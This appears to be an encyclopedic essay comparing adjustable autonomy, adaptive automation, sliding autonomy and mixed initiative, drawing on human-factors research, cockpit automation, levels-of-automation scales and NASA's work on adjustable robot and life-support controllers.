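# Adjustable autonomy, adaptive automation, sliding autonomy and mixed initiative: what the terms mean and why the differences matter

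## Background: how control came to move between people and machines

Adjustable autonomy, adaptive automation, sliding autonomy and mixed initiative all describe arrangements in which control of a task can pass between a person and a machine while the work goes on. For example, an airline pilot may switch on the autopilot after takeoff and take back control before landing, or an astronaut may let a robot arm unscrew a cover and then steer the arm by hand for the delicate part. The terms arose in separate research communities, mostly between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s, and these communities never agreed on a common vocabulary. Some authors treat two of the terms as synonyms, while others give the same term opposite meanings. Nearly all of them draw on older work in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and their definitions are hard to follow without it.

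### From "who does what" to "who does what and when"

Anyone who designs a system that includes both people and machines has to decide which jobs to give to each. Human factors researchers call this function allocation, and discussions of it usually start from a list in Fitts (1951), *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Inagaki (2003), *Adaptive Automation*, reprints the list. It has six strengths for humans: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. It has five for machines: responding fast and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and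 doing many things at once. The entries were bound to need revision because they were based on the machines of 1951, but they were outlasted by the method of comparing human and machine on each function and giving the function to whichever does it better.

William Rouse, an engineer who worked on cockpit automation, later called this comparison allocation and described two other ways designers divide the work. In leftover allocation, they automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. In economic allocation, they automate a function only where a machine costs less than hiring an operator. Both ignore what the work is like for the operator, who may end up unsure which functions are still a human responsibility. Comparison allocation is better in that respect, but critics found Fitts's list too general and not quantitative enough to design from. The engineer Thomas Sheridan objected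 that using it properly requires data about the particular context, which mostly do not exist. He still wanted to keep the list as a reminder that people and machines complement each other.

Inagaki's own objection is that all three habits yield a static allocation, in which whoever receives a function keeps it permanently. Even if a designer gives people only the functions they perform better than machines, they will not perform them better at every moment, because operators tire and some functions become difficult under time pressure. Inagaki therefore argues that designers should ask "who does what and when" rather than only "who does what".

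His example is an ordinary flight. Lateral navigation keeps the aircraft on its horizontal route, and vertical navigation manages its height. Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take back one or the other. If the designers had to fix one allocation for the whole flight, they would have four options, none of which an airline could use: no automation, automatic lateral navigation only, automatic vertical navigation only, or both automatic.

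An allocation that can change during operation is dynamic. Rouse traced the idea to a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974, which set out to apply artificial intelligence to the cockpit. The investigators kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action but the two conflicted. Fitts's list did not help them resolve these conflicts. Rouse recalled that the frustration led to the question of why a task should belong strictly to one party if either could do it acceptably.

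Inagaki calls a change in who has control "adaptive" only if it follows a criterion, such as safety, performance or the operator's workload. Control can also move without such a criterion. In Inagaki's example, pilots have prepared an automatic landing when air traffic control, because of a strong wind, sends them to the opposite runway, which has no equipment for automatic landings. They have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. The allocation is dynamic because control has moved from machine to human, but it has moved at a bad moment and for reasons unrelated to how well the pilots could cope.

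### Ten levels of automation

If the division of work can change, designers need a way to state what it is at a given moment. Most borrow the scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and arms. The condensed form that later authors use has ten levels of automation.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
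|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Taking the advice or not, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Carries it out after a delay, unless there is a veto | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
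| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 has the largest consequences. At level 5 the computer selects an action but carries it out only if a person approves. At level 6 it carries out the action when the time runs out, unless a person stops it. The two levels may be hard to tell apart when the operator is attentive and agrees with the computer. But if the operator doesn't respond because they are overloaded, confused or unconscious, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

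Inagaki argues that the operator has the final say only up to level 5. From level 6 upward, the design violates human-centred automation, the principle that a human must remain the final authority over the machine. This is perhaps a little strict, since an operator at level 6 can still veto the machine's action, but the veto is useful only to the extent that the operator has the time and attention to use it.

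Two aircraft safety systems fall on either side of the boundary. When a mid-air collision threatens, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system gives the pilots an instruction such as "climb". They are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds but may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. The system cannot fly the aircraft itself, and Inagaki puts it at level 4. An automatic system meant to keep combat aircraft from hitting the ground also begins with a warning, to pull up. If the pilot does not respond, the computer flies the manoeuvre, which puts the system at level 6. The case for level 6 is clear here because a pilot who has blacked out cannot approve anything.

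People have often used the scale for more than it can support. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found that the 1978 table ran to three pages, with arrows linking what the human does to what the computer does. Its title limited it to a "single elemental decisive step". Later authors reduced it to ten lines about the computer and applied those to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that level 6, in a version they adapted from the original, has the computer inform the human in plenty of time to stop it but doesn't list stopping it among the things the human can do.

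A single number for a whole machine is also a kind of average across its subtasks. *Autonomy*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, cites Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's point that such scales work best when applied to each subtask separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had already divided work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can then rate high on the scale for the first two and low for the others, as a radar display roughly does when it highlights certain contacts but leaves every decision to the operator.

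For the four terms, the more important limitation is that a level describes an arrangement at one moment but doesn't specify who may change it. For example, a robot might ask permission before every movement, which is level 5, while its software can switch it to level 7 whenever the operator seems overloaded. The operator approves each movement at level 5 but has no say in the switch. To account for this, Inagaki also applies the ten levels to the decision to reallocate a function.

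### Sharing control and trading it

Sheridan also distinguished two ways in which a human and a computer can divide a function. They share control when both work on it at the same time, and they trade control when they take turns being solely responsible for it.

Inagaki distinguishes three forms of sharing. One party may extend what the other can do, as power steering does for a driver. The computer may relieve the human of some effort, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the steering wheel to hold the car near the middle of its lane. Or the two may partition the function, with the driver steering while the computer manages the speed. The flight example is a case of trading instead. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink were still debating which of the two suits cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022).

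Trading control forces some decisions that sharing it can often avoid, such as when control passes and to whom. The party that receives control also has to know what state the work is in, which is harder than it sounds. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues (1999) built a robot arm to maintain a mock experiment bay like one a space station might carry. Only a human can remove the bay's protective blanket. The robot then undoes two bolts, lifts off the cover, changes a battery, tightens two more bolts and holds each finished crystal up to a camera so that a human expert can decide whether it stays.

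After the human has taken a turn, the robot's model of the bay may be wrong. In the extreme case, the person has forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot's next step relies on. Kortenkamp and colleagues expect that the error will more often be small, such as a tool at a slightly different angle. An earlier phase of the project used periodic camera scans of the whole work area, which were slow. In the later version, the robot looks for an item again only when its record of the item's position is old or an operation has failed.

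### Four terms and two disputes

The terms entered the literature at different times. Human factors researchers arrived at *adaptive automation* through the 1974 project. It roughly means automation that takes on more or less of the work during operation according to some criterion. Rouse wrote of adaptive aiding, which Inagaki treats as the same thing. *Mixed initiative* is a term from research on dialogue systems (programs that converse with a user) and on automated planning, where it was in use by 1999. It roughly means that either party may take the lead on parts of a joint task.

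A 1999 symposium on *adjustable autonomy* drew people from space robotics and from research on software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) starts from a definition in which an agent's level of autonomy changes dynamically with the situation. Roboticists use *sliding autonomy* for moving between remote control by a human and full autonomy. An early use of the term is in *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004), which describes three robots that docked a suspended beam. They worked on their own as long as all went well and accepted an operator's input at any time. Two years later, Sellner, Heger and colleagues wrote "sliding, or adjustable, autonomy" in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and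 Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, apparently treating the two terms as synonyms.

Johnson and colleagues list adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy, adaptive automation and two other terms as names for one family of approaches. They say that in each approach the system must decide during operation what to automate and how far. This cannot be true of all of them if "the system" means the machine. In the experiment bay, the user sets the robot's level of autonomy at the outset and can reset it at any time, and Kortenkamp and colleagues call that adjustable autonomy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, use the same term for entities that vary their own autonomy, typically agents that hand a decision to a human. The term fits both uses because "adjustable" does not specify who does the adjusting.

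One dispute is over who may start a change in autonomy. Starting a change is separate from approving or vetoing it, and a system can give these rights to different parties. The robot at the experiment bay is meant to stop and ask for help when something unexpected happens, even though the user sets its level of autonomy. The user can also interrupt the robot's planner and ask for changes, and the planner then draws up a new plan that follows those wishes as far as the safety rules allow. Kortenkamp and colleagues describe this as a form of mixed-initiative planning. Who may start a change also bears on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that accepts correction and shutdown.

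The other dispute is whether autonomy belongs to the machine alone or also depends on its task and situation. *Autonomy* mentions one measure, neglect tolerance, which is how long people can leave a robot alone. That makes autonomy look like a property of the robot, which an engineer can adjust by altering the robot alone. Johnson and colleagues, who separate being able to work without help from being free of outside control, hold that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. On their view, an unaltered robot may be fully autonomous in one task and helpless in the next, and changing what it does also changes the work of the people around it.

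## Adaptive automation: the machine changes its own level

In human factors research, adaptive automation usually means automation that takes over more of a task when the operator needs help and gives some of it back when the need has passed. In the narrow sense, the machine starts both changes. The researchers who developed the idea mostly expected the machine to start them, at least in emergencies, but several also wanted operators to approve changes or start some themselves. Recent reviews still differ on whether the term covers changes that the operator starts.

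### From adaptive aiding to adaptive automation

In 1977 Rouse proposed moving tasks between operator and machine to keep the operator's workload near an optimal level from one moment to the next. By 1988 he was calling the approach adaptive aiding and had set out what an aid must do to count as adaptive, in a passage quoted in a NASA memorandum, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003). The aid should give more help when task demands would otherwise push human performance below an acceptable level, and its interaction with the operator should become more streamlined as demands rise. Rouse also thought it "quite likely" that the aid would have to start the changes, so machine initiation was part of the concept early on, though as a prediction rather than a rule.

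When Rouse's group first described the idea to pilots in 1974 and 1975, their responses ranged from thoughtful warnings to ridicule. By 1987, Rouse found pilots positive but still cautious.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, applied the idea to fighter cockpits in a report for the US Navy. They worried that fixed automation turns pilots into monitors, who lose track of what the aircraft is doing and get out of practice at flying it. With adaptive automation, a pilot would control a function by hand while workload was moderate and pass it to the machine when workload peaked. They wanted to optimise workload rather than minimise it, so the system should also return work to a pilot who has too little to do. They acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

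The psychologist Mark Scerbo took a broader view in which, as Prinzel reports it, the system and the pilot share control over changes in the state of the automation. Prinzel also reports a consensus that adaptive automation can operate anywhere from level 3 to level 9 of Sheridan's scale, so the term doesn't imply that the machine does most of the work. Charles Billings and David Woods, by contrast, saw a potentially serious threat to pilots' authority and took "adaptive" to mean "self-adapting".

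Inagaki requires an adaptive change to follow a criterion, so the late switch of runways that forced pilots to land by hand does not qualify. Nobody had judged that landing by hand would be safer or that the pilots had attention to spare, and any such judgment would probably have favoured leaving the autopilot on. Inagaki considers dynamic allocation without a criterion almost useless, but observes that researchers who write about dynamic allocation usually assume a criterion, so in practice "dynamic" and "adaptive" allocation mean nearly the same thing. His definition does not specify who applies the criterion, so a pilot who hands over the navigation because the workload has become too high is also following one.

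### Events, measurements and models

If a machine is to apply the criterion, the criterion has to become a condition that a computer can check. Inagaki sorts these conditions into critical events, measurements of the operator and models of the operator. An event rule is the easiest to write:

*If critical event E occurs while the human is performing function F, then hand F to the automation.*

Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of a fighter aircraft whose defensive measures all become automatic when it begins a "pop-up" weapon delivery. The Aegis combat system on warships works similarly. The ship's commander sets a few rules, called doctrine, for the current situation. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares a missile when triggered by an event such as an enemy aircraft coming within a specified range, but the operator presses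 the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the ship defends itself, because an operator might not react in time.

Event rules are easy to build because they need no information about the operator, but this is also their main weakness. Their designers assume that the event will overload whoever is on duty, but the same emergency may overload one operator and leave another with spare capacity. Several rules can also interact in ways nobody foresaw. Parasuraman and colleagues explain that the Aegis rule base is deliberately small and simple so that the people who set it can understand its consequences.

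A measurement rule responds to the individual operator:

*If the operator's estimated workload falls below a set value while the automation is performing F, then hand F back to the human.*

A companion rule moves the function to the machine when the operator's workload is too high. The workload estimate may come from performance on the main task, a small extra task that measures the operator's spare capacity, the operator's own ratings, or physiological signals such as heart rate. Prinzel describes experiments that used electrical activity in the brain to regulate how engaged a person was with a tracking task. Physiological signals are attractive for supervisory work because a supervisor may think hard for a long time without pressing a button.

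The measure has to show which capacity is under strain as well as whether workload has risen. A pilot with too much to look at may still cope well with spoken messages, so a system that detects only "high workload" could take over work the pilot was managing well. Parasuraman and colleagues found that researchers had made less progress on identifying the strained capacity than on detecting changes in workload. Even establishing what an operator's workload was remains difficult. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025, about 28% of which relied on scales that people filled in afterwards.

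Another weakness is that automation triggered by poor performance helps only after the operator has begun to struggle, which is why Scerbo called such a system "entirely reactive". A threshold can also cause frequent switching. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe an operator whose performance drifts above and below the threshold every few seconds. The automation would switch back and forth just as often, and the switching could be worse with physiological signals. A designer could make the system wait before switching or average recent measurements, but help would then arrive even later.

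A model rule tries to act before performance drops:

*If two tasks that the human is doing at once need more of some mental resource than the human has, then hand one of them to the automation.*

This rule comes from Wickens's multiple-resource theory, in which people have separate, limited capacities for such things as verbal and spatial information. The rule applies when two tasks together demand more of at least one resource than the operator has. Two spatial tasks may therefore overload an operator who could handle a spatial task and a verbal task of the same difficulty.

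A queueing model that Walden and Rouse published in 1978 treats the pilot as a single server and the events that need attention as customers waiting in line, with large flight-control errors served ahead of the rest. The model predicts how long an event will wait, and automation could step in when the predicted wait is too long. An intent-inferencing model compares the operator's actions with stored scripts to work out what the operator is doing. If no script matches, it searches for a plan consistent with the operator's known goals, and if that fails too, it passes the actions to an error monitor.

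A model rule can only be as accurate as the theory behind it, and the theories disagree. Parasuraman and colleagues compare Wickens's account with one from the psychologist Tim Shallice, in which a trained operator may learn to run two demanding tasks as a single coordinated routine. A pilot doing the same two tasks could therefore trigger the automation under one theory but not the other. Prediction is even harder in combat because the enemy tries to be unpredictable.

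Parasuraman and colleagues suggested combining the three kinds of trigger because each fails in a different way. The choice of trigger also affects how much operators trust the system. In *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, Jessica Johnson (2025) found healthier trust when an event or the operator's state triggered the change and the system made the change transparent. When performance triggered the change and the switching was opaque or badly timed, the risks included lost trust, narrowed attention and poorer retention of skills.

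### Emergency, executive and automated-display logic

A trigger determines when a change begins, but not how much say the operator then has in it. In 1985, Barnes and Grossman distinguished three types of logic for critical events, and Inagaki later placed each on the ten-level scale.

| Logic | What the machine does when the event occurs | What is left to the human | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Starts the process and carries it out | No part in starting or approving it | 7 or higher |
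| Executive | Runs the steps that lead up to activating the process | The final decision to activate it | 5 |
| Automated display | Takes over the noncritical display work | The most important tasks | 7 or higher |

Emergency logic suits situations such as when a surface-to-air missile is already dangerously close. Inagaki accepts that under this logic the human may no longer be the final authority.

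Inagaki places automated-display logic at level 7 or higher, even though the human keeps the most important work, because the computer judges which tasks are critical, usually without involving the operator. The rating applies to that judgment, so it can be high even when the operator does the critical tasks entirely by hand.

Executive logic is the main reason not to equate "adaptive" with "the machine decides". The machine detects the event and starts the preparations without approval, then waits for a person to approve the last step. Inagaki counts this as adaptive, as do Parasuraman and colleagues, because the allocation still responds to a critical event. But by the time the operator sees the request, the machine has done everything short of activation, and under time pressure it may be easier to agree than to work out an alternative.

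Designers also disagree about what counts as approval. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) develops patterns for dividing work between naval operators and uncrewed boats. In its "human-approved execution" mode, a safety-critical action goes ahead after explicit approval or when a visible veto countdown runs out. The countdown is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, whereas a system using executive logic in Inagaki's sense would keep waiting for approval.

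Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that designers should make every effort to require consent for any action the automation takes, with rare exceptions for immediate threats to life. The designers of the Pilot's Associate, a US military programme to build a set of cooperating expert systems for the cockpit, took a similar view. They envisaged action without consent only where a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Parasuraman and colleagues also listed "Who does the adapting?" among the design questions to settle. Their possible answers included the system designer, the pilot, the adaptive system, and the adaptive system with input from the pilot, so in 1992 adaptive automation could include adaptation by the pilot.

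### Adaptive and adaptable

Many later authors would call that last option adaptable automation. The contrast between adaptable and adaptive comes from research on office software, where Reinhard Oppermann drew it in 1994. *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, by Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, restates it, describing an adaptable system as one that lets the user change certain settings and behaves accordingly, and an adaptive system as one that changes automatically, based on its assumptions about what the user needs. The vocabulary was not quite stable even here, since the subtitle of Oppermann's *Adaptive user support* (1994) refers to "manually and automatically adaptable software".

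Oppermann and colleagues treat "adaptive" and "adaptable" as ends of a spectrum with three steps between them. At the adaptive end, the system makes changes and the user has no control. In the first step away from that end, the system still initiates the change but informs the user beforehand. In the second, the system suggests features and the user selects among them. In the third, the user asks for a change and the system's tools carry it out. At the adaptable end, the user initiates everything. Executive logic is closest to the second step, because a person accepts or refuses the machine's proposal. It does not clearly fit a definition that offers only "adaptive" and "adaptable".

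Whether the user or the system should control adaptation depends on the job. Oppermann and colleagues recommend user control for office software, which people use for years and for their own purposes. They prefer automatic adaptation in teaching software, partly because students may finish the course before they learn to adjust the program. A tutoring program may also need to test students in unfamiliar situations, which it could not do if the students controlled every change.

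When automation researchers adopted the terms "adaptable" and "adaptive", "adaptable" came to mean that the operator changes the level of automation. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, and reserve "adaptive" for systems that change the level without manual intervention. They put the ordinary autopilot in a third category, static automation, even though pilots switch it on and off. Yet they call automation adaptable when a pilot raises or lowers its level to suit the workload or the phase of flight, so it is unclear whether a pilot who switches on the autopilot because the cockpit has become busy is using static or adaptable automation.

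O'Hara and Higgins avoid the word "adaptable" and treat an operator's command as one more trigger for adaptive automation, which they say agrees with most of the literature. They don't count a plain choice between manual and automatic operation in a nuclear plant as adaptive, because operators typically make it for reasons other than workload or a similar condition. Yet they do count a General Electric reactor control system in which operators choose among manual, semi-automated and automatic operation. The only change they describe this system making by itself is a return to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. This is an event trigger, but it does the opposite of Rouse's adaptive aiding, because it withdraws help when demands on the operator are likely to be rising.

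Both words are also used for changes other than the allocation of tasks. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, count systems as adaptive if they change the timing of tasks, the way they interact with the user or the information they present. By this standard, a phone that silences itself during a scheduled meeting is adaptive, although no task has passed between the user and the phone. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, use "adaptable" to mean that operators can choose how transparent the automation is.

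### Sheridan's separation and current definitions

In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) set out to sharpen the distinctions between the five terms in his title. The most important distinction here is between the level of automation and allocation authority, which is the right to decide which party performs a function. Two cockpits can have the same level of automation but different allocation authority. For example, the automation may hold altitude in exactly the same way in both, but the pilot decides when to engage it in one, while software engages it in the other when the pilot's workload rises.

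Supervisory control and adaptive control are different from adaptive automation. In supervisory control, a person directs a physical process through an intermediate computer. Engineers use "adaptive control" for controllers that adjust themselves as conditions change. An autopilot that alters its own responses as the aircraft speeds up uses adaptive control, but it hasn't taken any work from the pilot or given any back.

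Definitions since 2024 differ mainly in whether they include allocation authority. Vogl and colleagues give it to the machine. Johnson describes adaptive automation as dynamic reallocation of functions between people and autonomous agents. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe it as the process by which a team of humans and machines adapts the allocation of tasks and control to changing conditions. Neither Johnson nor van Tuijn and colleagues specify who starts the change.

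Bernabei and Costantino (2024) make the most explicit use of Sheridan's idea in *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge*, a review of 181 documents. They treat the holder of allocation authority as a third agent alongside the human and the machine that do the work. Automation is adaptable if the operator holds that authority and adaptive if the machine does. However, they call every dynamic arrangement "adaptive automation" because that is the most common label. This is understandable in a review of other people's papers, but it gives the whole family and one member of it the same name.

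Bernabei and Costantino also define a hybrid kind, in which the allocation authority can shift between human and machine. This is consistent with Scerbo's view that the pilot and the system share control over changes. It also raises Sheridan's question again, because the designer must also decide who may shift that authority.

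## Adjustable autonomy as limits set from outside the agent

The 1999 American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium on adjustable autonomy used the definition "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation", which does not specify who makes the adjustment. It covers both an astronaut taking over a robot arm and an arm handing a job to the astronaut. The symposium text also mentions agents that adjust their own autonomy, so the organisers did not assume that a person would always make the adjustment.

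Engineers at NASA and its contractor TRACLabs left it mainly to people, or to rules that people write, to adjust an agent's autonomy. So did researchers around Jeffrey Bradshaw at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe interpreted adjustable autonomy the opposite way, with the agent deciding when to hand over control.

### Why a Mars crew would want to adjust its machines

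Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues set out the NASA version in 1998 in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*. They call a system adjustable if it can change to one of many levels of autonomy while it runs, whether a human user, another system or the autonomous system itself makes the change. As written, this definition is no narrower than the symposium's. The emphasis on people comes from their design goal of letting users take as much control as they want whenever they want it, but seldom requiring them to.

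They use "level of autonomy" in four senses. A rover has more autonomy if it can carry out a more complex command ("find evidence of stratification in a rock" rather than "go straight 10 meters"), if it runs more of its own subsystems, if it works for longer without help, or if it will override a person in more circumstances. A system can have a high level of autonomy in one sense and a low level in another. A thermostat, for example, may run for years without help but does only one very simple thing.

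Measuring autonomy by whether a system can override a person fits awkwardly with the idea that people set the limits. By this measure, a rover that stops at a ledge when told to drive on is more autonomous than one that follows the command, even if the crew asked for the safeguard. Dorais and colleagues want the rover's software to prevent a crew member who is steering from accidentally overturning the rover or draining its batteries until communication fails. Their designs therefore limit both the software and the person, although people decide on those limits beforehand.

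The case for automation on Mars starts with communication delays and the crew's limited time. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, too long for people on Earth to steer a rover through a lengthy mission. The crew could steer it but would have little time to spare. One proposed timetable for 600 days on the surface gave each person an average of one hour a day for monitoring, maintaining and repairing equipment. By comparison, a space shuttle flight had dozens of people monitoring its systems around the clock. In a 90-day test in a closed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center, four crew members spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even though they had continuous ground support and only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need.

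Dorais and colleagues argue that autonomy should be adjustable because of what the crew would still have to do. Crew members have to switch off part of a system to calibrate or repair it. Some life-support processes lacked good enough sensors, so a person would have to take samples by hand and correct the controls. A rover might reach a place that is unusually interesting or dangerous, and a geologist might want to run its camera for a while and leave the driving to the software. They also argue that a rover that can call on a human for help is simpler to build than a fully autonomous one, which takes much of its builders' effort to prepare for situations it will probably never meet.

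The arguments based on poor sensors and limited software weaken as the technology improves. The other arguments depend less on the machine's shortcomings, since even an excellent life-support controller needs maintenance, and its users may want something other than what it would choose.

### Taking over one layer at a time

TRACLabs and Johnson Space Center built their controllers on 3T, a three-layer software architecture that also ran the robot arm at the experiment bay. The top layer makes plans. The middle layer turns a plan into a sequence of actions and checks whether each one has worked. The bottom layer consists of small programs called skills, which read the sensors and drive the hardware. The developers came to design each machine for full autonomy and then open its layers to people one at a time, starting at the top.

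Engineers used 3T in 1997 for a test in which four people lived for 91 days in a sealed chamber. Plants in another chamber turned the crew's carbon dioxide into oxygen, and the 3T controller moved gases between the crew, the plants and a waste incinerator. The engineers designed the controller so that a human could replace the software in any layer.

| Layer | What the software did | What a person could do |
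|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divided stored oxygen between the crew and the incinerator, and scheduled the airlock | Choose the strategy |
| Sequencing | Ordered the steps for moving gas, and ran recovery procedures after a warning | Order the steps by hand |
| Skills | Connected the software to the gas-transfer hardware | Reroute the gas by hand, and fine-tune set points and alarm thresholds |

An engineer could switch off only the automatic transfer of oxygen, try a different flow, and then switch the automatic transfer back on. The software also adapted its control automatically when someone removed a sensor for calibration, and it prompted the engineers for laboratory results that its sensors could not provide.

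The controller ran around the clock for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, at the life-support workstation. In this test, gas transfer took them six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each incineration (every four days) and three for each harvest (every 16 to 20 days), for a total of about 18 to 20 hours a week. The earlier figure covers the whole life-support workstation and the later one only gas transfer, so the comparison probably overstates the time the software saved.

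By default, Kortenkamp and colleagues' software for the robot arm prompted the user before each basic action to choose whether the human or the robot should do it. The user could also take over everything by remote control, or leave the rest of the job to the robot. The software skipped the prompt for jobs that only a person could do, such as removing the protective blanket.

The software was useful even with its autonomy at the lowest setting. In a 3T system for the space shuttle's robot arm, astronauts could operate the arm themselves while the software tracked their steps and checked for malfunctions and for skipped procedures. Astronauts who tried the system in 1997 reacted well, but asked the developers to work on this monitoring mode first because the shuttle's electronics would not support autonomous operation for some time.

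By 2008, much of the same team had moved the settings into the written procedures that astronauts and flight controllers follow. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues let a person mark a procedure, a step or a single instruction as manual, automated or automated with consent. An instruction without its own setting takes the setting of the step that contains it. When the setting is automated with consent, the software waits for the person's approval before it acts, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. If the person refuses, the software stops the whole procedure, so anyone who wants to do one step by hand has to change its setting beforehand.

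Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote that human control over these settings distinguishes their approach from others. Their earlier robot arm had worked in much the same way, so the contrast is with systems in which software chooses the settings. The operators' control was also limited, because whoever wrote the procedure decided which instructions a person could switch between manual and automated, taking into account the available instruments and NASA's flight rules.

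The team tested the idea on a simulated space station in which a power switch had tripped. They ran the same 16-step procedure once with every step manual and once with eight steps automated, and it worked both times. Anecdotally, the second run seemed faster, mainly because nobody had to search through display pages for readings. The test supports the claim that one procedure can serve at several levels of autonomy, which matters to NASA because a rewritten procedure needs costly recertification. Because the testers changed the settings just before each run, the test is weaker evidence for changing levels during a procedure, which is closer to what the symposium meant by "dynamically".

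### Being able and being allowed

In these procedures, an instruction may be labelled manual because no instrument exists to automate it or because a flight rule reserves it for a person. An engineer could install the missing instrument, but only someone with authority over the flight rules could change the rule.

*Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) bases its account on this distinction. The descriptive dimension of autonomy, self-sufficiency, is what an agent can do without help. The prescriptive dimension, self-directedness, is how free the agent is to choose what it does. A skilled surgeon who may not operate without a supervisor has more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, while the reverse is true of an untrained volunteer whom nobody supervises.

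They then sort actions into sets. *Potential* actions are all those that the system's designers have described to it, for any situation. *Possible* actions are the potential ones that some agent could carry out in the present situation, and *performable* actions are the possible ones that a particular agent could carry out. *Permitted* actions are those the rules allow, and *obligated* actions are those the rules require. If the rules are consistent, every obligated action is also permitted. Neither the permitted set nor the performable set contains the other, because a machine can lack permission for an action it is able to perform, or lack the ability to perform an action it is permitted.

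The Personal Satellite Assistant makes a convenient example. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues (2003), in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, describe it as a flying robot the size of a softball, which NASA was designing for use inside spacecraft. Suppose that one is at work on a space station where its designers have described five actions to it:

| Potential action | Possible now? | Performable by the robot? | Permitted? | Obligated? |
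|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the air in the laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enter the sleeping quarters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Replace an air filter | Yes, by an astronaut | No | Yes | No |
| Inspect a sealed module | No | No | Yes | No |
| Report its position every five minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues distinguish four things that people can adjust: permissions, obligations, possibilities and capabilities. Permissions are the simplest. If the crew suspects an air leak near the bunks, an astronaut can let the robot into the sleeping quarters for an hour. This gives the robot one more option during that hour without changing its capabilities.

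The astronaut might also require the robot to announce itself at the door, or to report its position every minute while it is inside. Each of these obligations makes the robot a little less self-directed, because it can no longer choose to do otherwise. Waiving the five-minute report would have the opposite effect.

People adjust an agent's possibilities by changing its situation. When an astronaut opens the sealed module, the robot can inspect it, although nobody has changed the robot or its rules. Changing the situation can also restrict the robot. A closed door keeps it out of the sleeping quarters even if its software fails to enforce the rule against going in.

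Capabilities belong to the robot. If engineers fit a gripper and the software to use it, the robot can replace the air filter. It already had permission, but that made no difference while it couldn't do the job. This is a reason to review a machine's permissions whenever someone upgrades it, because people may have granted some of them without much thought when the machine couldn't use them.

The line between possibilities and capabilities is not always sharp. A charged battery, for example, could count as part of the robot or part of its situation. The line between these two and the rules matters more, because a change of rule affects what the robot does only if something makes the robot follow the rule, whereas a closed door or a missing gripper limits the robot without any enforcement.

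### Policies that do not need the agent's consent

In the 1997 test, engineers gave their manual commands through the autonomous software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. The engineers' control therefore depended on how the programmers had written the software. This arrangement is reasonable when one team builds the whole system, but riskier when the agents come from many programmers and some may be faulty or malicious.

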